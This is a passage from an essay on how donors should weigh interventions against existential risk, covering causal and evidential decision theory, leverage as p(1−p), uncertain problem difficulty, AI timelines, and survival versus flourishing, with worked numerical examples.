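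A causal decision theorist would answer that the civilisation's competence is already settled. Suppose the donor had a friend who knew whether their civilisation was competent. The friend would recommend respirators either way, because 71% is better than 70% if it is competent and 21% is better than 20% if it isn't. A donor who can predict this advice has little need to hear it. Civilisations with campaigning donors do survive more often, but each would have had a slightly better chance if its donors had bought respirators.

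This seems the stronger argument for someone choosing interventions, since campaigning would give the donor encouraging news about their civilisation without improving it. Neal defends the causal answer by describing versions of Newcomb's problem that could happen, in which the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He reasons similarly about voting, where a person's choice is evidence about what similar people will do. The donor's choice may likewise be evidence about what other donors will do, but on the causal view the donor should still count only the effects of their own decision.

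The two theories will often agree anyway, because the donor already knows a lot about their civilisation and their own motives. Ellery Eells used this point to defend evidential decision theory, an argument known as the tickle defence. In his example, a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Once a person notices the urge, whether they smoke gives them no further evidence about the gene. Similarly, suppose the donor, after allowing for everything they know, thinks a competent civilisation is 30% likely, and gives themselves a 52% chance of campaigning in a competent civilisation and 50% in any other. Choosing to campaign would then be worth only 0.8 percentage points as good news, less than the respirators' one point, so both theories favour respirators.

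Vassend objects that evidential decision theorists who argue this way are in effect holding common causes fixed, which is causal reasoning. Stern adds that the defence fails if a predictor also knows whether people act on their urges.

### Can one rule satisfy both sides?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute is about what to condition on. They kept the evidential rule but treated a choice as an intervention, which sets the donor's action from outside the causal graph. Nothing about the civilisation causes an intervention, so the donor's choice is no evidence of the civilisation's competence, and the evidential rule then gives 36% for respirators and 35% for the campaign. The two sides could then agree on the rule and disagree only about whether a real choice is an intervention. An evidential decision theorist may well deny that it is,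 because the civilisation helped shape the donor's decision.

This reconciliation can fail when people are unsure of the underlying probabilities. In an example from Stern, one forecaster gives both rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance, and another gives both 40%. If you think each forecaster is equally likely to be right and it then rains in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more. Your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 60% to about 67%, although neither event affects the other. Similarly, a donor's choice could be evidence about their civilisation if rival theories gave different probabilities of the donor making that choice.

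Stern suggests closing this gap by counting a choice as genuine only if every option had the same objective chance just beforehand. Every theory would then give the choice the same chance, so the choice could not favour one theory over another. This is a strong assumption, since upbringing and personality clearly incline people one way or another, and Stern stops short of insisting on it. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, identifies three problems with the approach and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the causal theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s.

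Another difficulty, which directly affects people who condition on survival, arises when someone knows a result of their choice in advance. In Stern's example, a burglar has picked one of 1,000 houses at random and will break down its door. You look into a reliable crystal ball and see your door lying broken tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, the chance that the burglar chose your house is only 1 in 1,000, but if you don't, he very probably did. Kicking the door therefore looks like a way to prevent burglary, even for someone who treats their choice as an intervention. Stern recommends reasoning as though something independent of both you and the burglar will break the door, in which case kicking it makes no difference to the chance of a burglary.

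Survival plays the same role as the broken door when a donor keeps supposing it while comparing actions. In the pandemic example, building a network would then seem to lower the probability of masks from 56% to 20%. Stern's correction would remove this illusion, because if something else guaranteed survival, masks would have a 20% chance with or without the network, but then neither would be needed for survival. The donor should drop the supposition before deciding what to fund, because under it the probability of survival is 1 whatever they do.

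## Giving most weight to the worlds that effort can change

A donor who stops supposing survival still has to decide which kind of world to plan for. In the running example the likeliest world is hard, while most surviving worlds are easy, so the two methods give opposite advice. Both leave out leverage, which is how much a unit of effort changes the chance of survival in a given kind of world. The same correction works for both:

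weight of a world = probability of that world × leverage available in it.

Added together, these weights give the rise in the overall chance of survival from one unit of effort.

To estimate leverage, suppose for now that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of survival by the same amount everywhere. If L is the log-odds, the chance of survival is p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−L</sup>), and differentiating this gives dp/dL = p(1 − p). So for a small shift,

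gain in the chance of survival ≈ shift in log-odds × p(1 − p).

In the running example, this gives:

| Kind of world | Probability | p(1 − p) | Probability × p(1 − p) | Share of leverage | Share of surviving worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.027 | 23% | 66% |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.2400 | 0.072 | 61% | 29% |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.0475 | 0.019 | 16% | 5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.118 | 100% | 100% |

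Most of the leverage is in the middling world, which neither method would have picked. A donor who has already worked out each world's share of the cases where humanity survives can get the same answer by multiplying that share by the chance that humanity would have failed in that world. The easy world then loses nine-tenths of its weight, because humanity had a nine-in-ten chance of surviving there anyway.

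The general programme from earlier fits the assumption quite well. It added 2, 5 and 1 percentage points to the chance of survival in easy, middling and hard worlds, each a shift of roughly 0.2 in log-odds. The programme tailored to hard worlds shifted the log-odds there by about 0.5. If the same money could buy a shift of 0.5 in any one kind of world, a programme tailored to middling worlds would raise the overall chance of survival by 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the general programme, 1.2 for one tailored to hard worlds and 1.1 for one tailored to easy worlds. To beat the general programme, a tailored one has to shift the log-odds in its own world about 1.6 times as far as the general programme does if that world is middling, 4.4 times if it is easy and 6.2 times if it is hard.

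These weights are valid only for small shifts. A government might shift the log-odds by 3 in whichever world it prepared for, which would multiply the odds of survival by about 20. It would do more good by preparing for the hard world, where there is more room for improvement. Perfect safety there would add 0.40 × 95 = 38 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, compared with 0.30 × 60 = 18 in the middling world. With these numbers, preparing for the hard world does more good than preparing for the middling one once the shift is larger than about 2.7.

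### Hidden difficulty

A donor who knew only the overall chance of survival, 0.41, would estimate the leverage as 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419. That is about twice the correct figure of 0.118. Forethought explains this kind of gap with a "hidden-difficulty model", which Carlo Leonardo Attubato devised. The model assumes that an outcome has some objective chance p, which the planner doesn't know. One way to picture p is to imagine running many almost identical copies of our civilisation and counting the fraction that succeed. If B is the default log-odds and E is extra effort, then

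p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(B + αE)</sup>).

The control parameter α is how far one unit of effort shifts the log-odds. A little more effort raises p at a rate of αp(1 − p), which Forethought calls movability. The planner has to average this over everything p might be. Write m for the mean of p. The mean of p<sup>2</sup> is m<sup>2</sup> plus the variance of p, so if α doesn't depend on p,

expected movability = α × (mean of p − mean of p<sup>2</sup>) = α × [m(1 − m) − variance of p].

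In the running example, the mean of p<sup>2</sup> is 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.0025 = 0.292. The variance is therefore 0.292 − 0.41<sup>2</sup> = 0.1239, and the expected movability is 0.2419 − 0.1239 = 0.118 times α, which matches the table. Not knowing the kind of world reduces the donor's expected leverage by 51%, from 0.2419α to 0.118α. Expected leverage would be zero if every world were either certain to survive or certain not to.

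Forethought used the model to estimate how hard it is to influence flourishing, defined here as the chance of a mostly great future. It first had to represent near-total ignorance about p. Treating every value of p as equally likely makes a chance below 1 in 10,000 about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%, so it is less neutral than it looks. Forethought preferred to start from the Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped distribution with more weight near 0 and 1. By the formula above, the Jeffreys prior reduces expected movability by exactly half, compared with a third for the uniform distribution.

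It then considered how great futures might come about. If a future's value is the product of many independent factors, very few futures will be mostly great. But good institutions and habits of reasoning may improve themselves, so a civilisation that starts with good enough ones could be drawn towards flourishing. Forethought's best guess for our civilisation puts most probability very close to zero, with perhaps 10% between 0.1 and 0.95 and a small bump near 1. This distribution reduces the expected movability of flourishing by about 60%.

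The reduction is smaller for survival than for flourishing, because people know more about survival. Near misses with nuclear weapons are evidence that survival was never guaranteed, but humanity has survived with its present technology, so it might last if progress largely stopped. On Forethought's numbers, the adjustment roughly doubles the value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing.

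Forethought is cautious about this result because survival and flourishing are very abstract categories, and it recommends paying most attention to how promising particular interventions are. It also finds the penalties surprisingly small, even for distributions that look almost completely predetermined. A factor of two is minor when people are this uncertain, and a mistake about α could easily have a larger effect.

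### When effort achieves more in some worlds than in others

If α varies between worlds, the weight of each becomes its probability × α × p(1 − p). The hard world would then outweigh the middling one if effort shifted its log-odds more than 3.8 times as far. This could happen if hard worlds are neglected. If most people are preparing for a middling world, they have probably taken the best projects for that world, while the best projects for a hard world are still available.

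Hard worlds could also have less leverage than the simple calculation suggests. For example, if survival in a hard world requires every country that can make dangerous viruses to accept inspections, a campaign that persuades half of them may achieve nothing. If the donor knows that total spending will fall far short of what is needed, the hard world gets no weight.

| Assumption about effort | Easy | Middling | Hard |
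| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It shifts the log-odds equally everywhere | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| It shifts them five times as far in hard worlds | 14% | 37% | 49% |
| It achieves nothing in hard worlds | 27% | 73% | 0% |

Using an average value of α doesn't fix the donor's calculation either, because α may be high where p(1 − p) is low. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates the general mistake with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An hour's work on the box is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about a half, wrongly gives $250.

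### Problems of unknown difficulty

A donor facing a threshold usually doesn't know where it is. Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in which people solve a problem of difficulty D completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before that. He meant it for one-off problems, such as research questions or political changes, where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test of this uncertainty, no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

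He approximates this ignorance by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. If people spend z in total, then

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and one more unit of resources adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Every doubling of resources adds the same amount, so each further unit adds less.

Suppose a drug that works against every dangerous virus would take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years to develop. If the world spends 1,000 researcher-years, it has a 25% chance of success. Another 1,000 would add about 7.5 percentage points, and the 1,000 after that about 4.4.

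This gives different advice from the log-odds model. If the world were going to spend 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success would be 50%, which is where p(1 − p) is highest. Yet one more researcher-year would add only a tenth as much to that chance as it would if the world were going to spend 1,000. So when difficulty is this uncertain, the donor needs to know both how likely success is and how much other people will spend.

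Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail when people know more about the problem. There may be a slow, reliable method that requires 100,000 units, in which case much of the probability should be assigned to that figure. Researchers may also be able to tell that they are nowhere near a solution. For example, nobody expects spending another $100 on nuclear fusion to solve it today.

If people have spent 10,000 researcher-years on the drug without success, they can rule out the lower half of the range. They should then consider the next researcher-year twice as likely to succeed as they would have estimated at the outset. But they may have been trying the wrong approach. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a researcher who can't tell whether a failure means a bad idea or a hard problem. The best strategy in the model is to alternate between trying new approaches and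 going back to old ones.

A best guess about difficulty can make a project look far better than it is. Suppose the best guess is that the drug needs 1,500 researcher-years, the world will spend 1,000, and a new programme would add 1,000 more. The programme seems certain to make the difference, but under the wide range above it raises the chance of success by only 7.5 percentage points. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* raises the concern that people make a milder version of this mistake about AI alignment. It recommends a "moderate fatalism", the view that your work is unlikely to make the difference but is still worth doing for the small chance that it will.

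### Whether to work early or late

The dates of future dangers are also uncertain, so a planner must divide effort between worlds where a danger comes soon and worlds where it comes late. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked what kinds of work are best done first, and argued that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another danger was more important, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

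Other work gains from an early start. Changing to a better direction helps more the sooner people do it, and people who train early can use their skills for more years. An hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through many stages in order, and adding people at the end can't make up for lost time, though Ord was least sure about this effect. He concluded that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards.

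Cotton-Barratt then pointed out a reason to do some specific research early, and Ord added it to his essay. If a danger comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each person's contribution matters more. People in the future can still work on late dangers, but only people working now can prepare for early ones.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with its arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"). In his first model, the relative value of a little extra work on the soon problem is the product of three ratios. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and he used the medians:

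- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, because people could see it more clearly.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, so each unit of work on the soon problem would add 10 times as much.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase when the danger arrives. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later problem.

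The estimates varied enough to reverse either conclusion. For instance, the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt mainly concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also suspected that people were neglecting the soon scenario for fear of looking foolish. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will most likely look afterwards as though they wasted their time.

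### Short or long AI timelines

By 2026 many people thought "soon" meant a few years, and the argument had shifted to whether those years deserved extra weight. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued against planning for any single date. He gave a median of 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

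Ord's example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, which lowers the book's value by 20%. He accepted that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases. He urged governments to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, but thought people already working on AI risk might be preparing too little for it arriving late.

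A post from the newsletter *Multiplier* does this weighting explicitly and reaches a different conclusion. It starts from rough figures by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It then multiplies the figure for each period by a guess about leverage, on the grounds that an early crisis would be more neglected and that people can see more clearly what to do about it.

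| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative leverage | Weighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Using the unweighted shares, the degree is slightly better than starting work at once, because 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 is more than 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the weighted shares, the degree scores about 60 and starting work at once scores 87. The post says its leverage figures may be totally wrong, but the degree stops being worthwhile if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following years.

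The best answer also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It judges that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk in the 2027 case. Funders seem to have more leverage in the 2035 case, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. Their money could also grow in the meantime, and they might later be able to buy large amounts of trustworthy AI labour. Forethought also adjusts for how good the future would be in each case, which slightly favours 2035.

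Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects arguments for focusing on short AI timelines and for focusing on long ones. Two of them give opposite advice depending on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and should concentrate on those. But someone who thinks it is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AI comes late, and should concentrate on long timelines.

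The leverage of effort is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that humanity survives. Say an optimist puts that chance at 60% if AI comes soon and 95% if it comes late. The leverage is then 0.24 in the first case and about 0.05 in the second. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 2% and 30%, the leverage is about 0.02 and 0.21. Even if the two agreed about when AI will arrive, they could both be right, given their beliefs about survival, to prepare for different dates.

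Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. One reason is that people can switch from short-term to long-term plans more easily than the reverse. He acknowledges that in theory a planner should weigh every date by its probability, and that people in different jobs should aim at different dates.

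New forecasts change these weights even if the leverage in each period stays the same. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Anyone who accepts this forecast should put the chance that a five-year project comes too late at well above one in five.

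### A short window or a pause

People who expect advanced AI soon still disagree about what to do with the time. For a few years, AI systems may be about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. One plan is to make those years safer, for instance by using the systems for safety research. Another is to persuade governments to stop AI development before those years end. MIRI's *The Problem* supports stopping, and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

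This choice depends heavily on the default chance of survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause has a 10% chance of happening anyway. A pessimist gives humanity a 5% chance of survival without a pause and 50% with one, while an optimist gives 70% and 85%. Work that raises the log-odds of surviving the window by 0.1 adds about 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of survival on the pessimist's estimates and 1.9 on the optimist's. To add as much, a campaign for a pause would have to raise the chance of a pause by about 1 percentage point on the pessimist's estimates, but by nearly 13 on the optimist's. The two may therefore back different plans even if they agree about how hard it is to persuade governments.

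A pause is also worth more if people use it to make the world permanently safe. A *FAQ* posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 considers whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help. Reprogenetics means choosing or altering the genes of future children, and the author hopes it will produce many people intelligent enough to solve AI alignment or find another way out. The children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so the FAQ accepts that the work is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. But it argues that confidence in such an early date is unjustified, and that very short timelines offer few ways to survive anyway unless alignment is easy. It also argues that the work is neglected, asking whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up the enhancement of human intelligence.

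Its main calculation uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Suppose AGI causes extinction unless enhanced humans have made the world safe first, and that extra work lets them do this in 40 years instead of 50. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, this is 0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, it is still about 1 point.

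At 30%, which is closer to some recent forecasts, the gain is practically zero. But a planner who gives the 30% rate an 80% chance and the 5% rate a 20% chance should still value the ten years at about 1 point, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Because the value is again probability times leverage, a planner who thinks long timelines are unlikely can still have good reason to work on something that helps only if they happen.

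The ten-year speedup is hard to justify, because being the third person in a field doesn't show that anyone can bring its results forward by a decade. If a grant brought them forward by only one month, from year 50, it would gain about 0.03 percentage points at the 5% rate, or 0.007 after allowing for the 80% chance that the rate is 30%. The FAQ also leaves out the ways that enhancing human intelligence could increase the risk from AGI. If some of the enhanced children grew up to build AGI sooner, the leverage in those worlds would be negative.

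## Counting how good the saved worlds would be

Probability times leverage shows where effort saves humanity most often, but it counts every saved future as equally good. A donor who expects some futures to be much better than others needs a third factor:

weight of a world = probability × leverage × value of its future if humanity survives.

A common shortcut is to multiply the gain in the chance of survival by the average value of the future. Phil Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, pointed out that this can be badly wrong, because a world that only just avoided a catastrophe may have a much better or worse future than average, depending on the catastrophe.

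### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's example concerns human psychology. Violence may keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace. Or people may always keep some anger and impulsiveness, which would break out from time to time in world wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of civilisation, but war is much more likely to destroy the violent kind, so preventing war mostly saves violent worlds. Here are some invented numbers:

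| | Peaceful world | Violent world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | +10 | −4 |
| Chance that an asteroid destroys humanity | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that war destroys humanity | 2% | 30% |

Preventing the asteroid is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = +0.03. Preventing the war is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.30 × 4 = −0.5. It saves humanity 16 times as often, but in 15 of every 16 cases the saved world is a violent one. (The sum covers only the long-run future, and leaves out everyone the war would kill.)

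Preventing the war has a negative value only because violent futures are assumed to be much worse than nothing. If they were worth more than about −0.67, preventing the war would do good. If they were worth +1, preventing it would be worth 0.25, over four times as much as preventing the asteroid. Even then, a donor who multiplied the 16% by the average value of 5.5 would get 0.88, more than three times the true figure.

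One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that people need to think much about which world they are saving. The commenter argued that the long-run value of the future depends mostly on very broad considerations, which may well outweigh any difference between the two psychologies. For example, agents tend to seek what makes them happier, and there isn't much reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure. Someone replied that this was plausible, but that people should do the analysis before relying on its result. The commenter's reasons do suggest that the future will be good on average, but justifying the shortcut would require showing that peaceful and violent futures are about equally good, which is a stronger claim.

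Other commenters questioned the link between war and the distant future. Some wars start by accident, and a war triggered by a false radar alarm is little evidence of how violent people are. Human behaviour may also change greatly over centuries. One commenter compared the argument to letting a child keep a gun because, if something goes wrong, that only shows the child would always have been reckless. Trammell agreed that this was a good reason not to rely heavily on his example. The general point still holds, because the link could equally run through technology or institutions.

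Counting how good the saved worlds would be can also change which intervention looks best. Suppose the donor's respirators saved humanity from a terrorist's virus. Then the world contained somebody who wanted to kill everyone and was able to try, and the next such person may not use a virus. Defences that work against many kinds of attack are therefore worth more than they seemed. Other interventions would tend to save good worlds. Trammell thought, for example, that efforts to make people care about more kinds of beings would reduce existential risk only if they first made people more compassionate.

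The practical value of this reasoning is less clear. Lukas Gloor wrote in 2022 that he often used it but wasn't sure he had ever got a useful conclusion from it. He suggested that in worlds where it matters, people are very uncertain to begin with, and very uncertain people tend to achieve less. He saw a possible use for it in choosing combinations of interventions. For example, research on AI alignment matters most if alignment is neither very easy nor very hard. In such worlds some developers would build dangerous systems without the research, so it should go together with efforts to make developers more careful.

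### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill's Better Futures series, which Forethought released in August 2025, uses the earlier formula that multiplies the chance of survival (S) by flourishing (F). The series measures F as a fraction of the best that is feasible.

Because the factors multiply, eliminating the risk to survival can multiply the total by at most 1/S, which is 1.25 if survival is 80% likely. As MacAskill points out, raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good.

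Much of the case for flourishing depends on how much room there is for improvement. Raising F to its maximum gains S(1 − F), while raising S to its maximum gains F(1 − S), so flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. The donor in the running example puts survival at 0.41, so they should consider flourishing the larger problem only if they expect surviving worlds to achieve less than 41% of what is feasible.

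The rest of the case is that few people work on flourishing. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the series notes that the American government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. They spend far less than this on prevention, but clearer warnings could lead them to spend more. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay much to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake.

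The supplement's rough guesses are that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, the last two figures cancel and flourishing comes out ahead by a factor of 100. The supplement concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", presumably because the figures are so rough.

Many readers objected that survival is much less certain than the series suggests. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites estimates of 1% and 4% for the risk of extinction this century, and Ord's 16% for existential risk as a whole. One commenter, who works full time on AI alignment, thought estimates below 10% were not viable once people looked at the problem in detail, and that people grow more pessimistic the longer they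 study it. Another replied that this could be a selection effect, because people who find the arguments weak have little reason to stay in the field or write about it.

The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the argument from scale works as long as the probability of survival is higher than the level of flourishing, measured as a percentage of the best possible. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who are very pessimistic about survival. If survival is at 5% and flourishing at 10%, raising survival to 100% would add 0.095 to expected value, while raising flourishing to 100% would add 0.045.

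Tractability is the more serious objection. One company or foundation can stockpile respirators or pay for alignment research, but deciding who may own other star systems, or what rights digital minds should have, probably requires many governments to agree, and much of the work may be too early to matter. It's also harder to know whether such work helps. In the forum discussion, one person argued that survival is good only if the future is good, whereas promoting flourishing is good almost by definition. Another answered that particular projects are less reliably good than the general aim. For instance, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but digital minds could soon outnumber humans and take power from them.

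MacAskill replies that work on AI safety and pandemics looked just as hopeless a decade earlier, until concerted effort made it tractable. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anybody is safer as a result. The question is fair, because new organisations and trained researchers show that a field can grow, but not that it has reduced the risk. Forethought's own later adjustment for hidden difficulty also favours survival, by a factor of about two.

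Some critics think that the effects of any improvement short of preventing extinction will fade over time. Forethought answers that values, institutions and the division of resources could become locked in this century and then last indefinitely. If that is wrong, the donor should go back to funding work on survival, where success at least prevents a permanent loss.

The model also assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising S would do harm, as in Trammell's extreme case. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, explained in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (April 2026) that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures were very unlikely.

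### Worlds that need saving

Multiplying S by F can mislead even when F is positive, because F averages over all surviving worlds and the donor's effort saves only some of them. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible future. The badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%.

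| | Share of well-run worlds | Average flourishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All worlds | 50% | 10% |
| Worlds that survive without help | 61% | 12% |
| Worlds saved from a catastrophe | 5% | 1.9% |

Forethought compares the first and last rows and finds that preventing a catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. Someone who conditions on survival would start from the middle row and overestimate the saved world's value more than sixfold.

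The size of the drop depends on how the intervention works. The table is for an intervention that prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in both worlds. If it instead shifts the log-odds of survival equally, the saved worlds average about 2.4%. An asteroid defence would save well-run and badly run worlds equally often, so its saved worlds would average 10%.

One commenter on MacAskill's forum post thought that endangered worlds might not have worse futures, because competition between companies and countries drives much of the risk from AI but has also produced a great deal of progress. A single world government might be safer but lead to a duller, poorer future. MacAskill doubted that competition would work as well after AGI, when there may be few discoveries left to compete over, though he said he felt torn about centralisation.

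Another commenter's estimate of the risk depended mostly on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, which seem to have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill answered that donors should picture a world where their contribution made the difference. In a better-run world, somebody else would already have done the work, so he expects a world that needed the donor's help to be "a pretty messed up world". This argument works well for obvious precautions that any competent government would take. It is weaker for an idea that nobody else was likely to have, because even a well-run world might have missed it.

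Forethought also gives a technical reason to think the opposite, that the worlds at greatest risk have the most to lose. If much more efficient AI algorithms are possible, an AI takeover is more likely, because developers have less time to react. But the same algorithms would let a surviving civilisation do more with its resources. Forethought thinks the argument from badly run worlds is stronger, but calls this debatable.

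### How long a saved world lasts

A saved world is also worth less if something else will soon destroy it. Thorstad (2023) therefore argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk usually makes reducing risk less important, and that people who think the risk is very high have misjudged this.

His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century the same value c and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then c(1 − r)/r, which is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20%, but nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Now suppose the donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr, and a world that gets through is worth c/r, counting this century and all that follow. So

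gain = fr × c/r = fc.

Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. If the donor can remove a fixed number of percentage points, the work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century at a risk of 2%, but a twentieth of a century at 20%.

The problem remains even if the future improves. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also considers centuries whose value grows with the square of their number, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth nearly 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. Without growth, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would add only five-ninths of the value of a present century.

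The main reply is that the present is a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough not to, but if it survives this period the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk extremely valuable, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk tiny. The table gives his values, in centuries, for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century:

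| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

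Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short period of danger unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how or when. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology can create dangers faster. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Engineered diseases and hostile AI could presumably reach settlements on Mars too.

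He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the danger. This is a large omission, because many of the people he is arguing against expect that to happen. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, suggests that a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other existential risks. It adds that such AI is either impossible or arrives only once, and humanity either survives that transition or doesn't, whereas a war could break out in any century.

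The donor doesn't have to be confident in any of this. If there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and are followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone makes the donor's work worth 16 centuries. As with long AI timelines, nearly all the value comes from the less likely case. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against people who are almost sure that the risk will stay high.

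Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of the paper, debated how sure anyone could be that risk will fall. One argued that the surprising claim is that risk is high now, after a long history in which it must have been low, and that people who accept this should not find it much more surprising that risk will fall again. He asked readers whether, if they woke from a frozen sleep in the 41st century, they would expect the world to be as dangerous as it is today. A second commenter pointed out that this thought experiment conditions on survival. Suppose it's equally likely that risk stays at 20% per century or falls at once to 0.1%. After 20 centuries, humanity has about a 1% chance of still existing in the first case and 98% in the second, so anyone who wakes up can be almost certain that the risk fell. A donor today doesn't know whether humanity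 will survive that long, and so should stay at even odds.

MacAskill points out that later risk, whatever its size, affects both factors alike. A better civilisation that dies out in the next century loses its value, just as a rescued one does. High later risk may be a reason to help people alive today instead, as Thorstad suggests, but it is no reason to prefer flourishing to survival. This assumes that the donor can't change the later risk. MacAskill thinks that work that could change it, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on flourishing.

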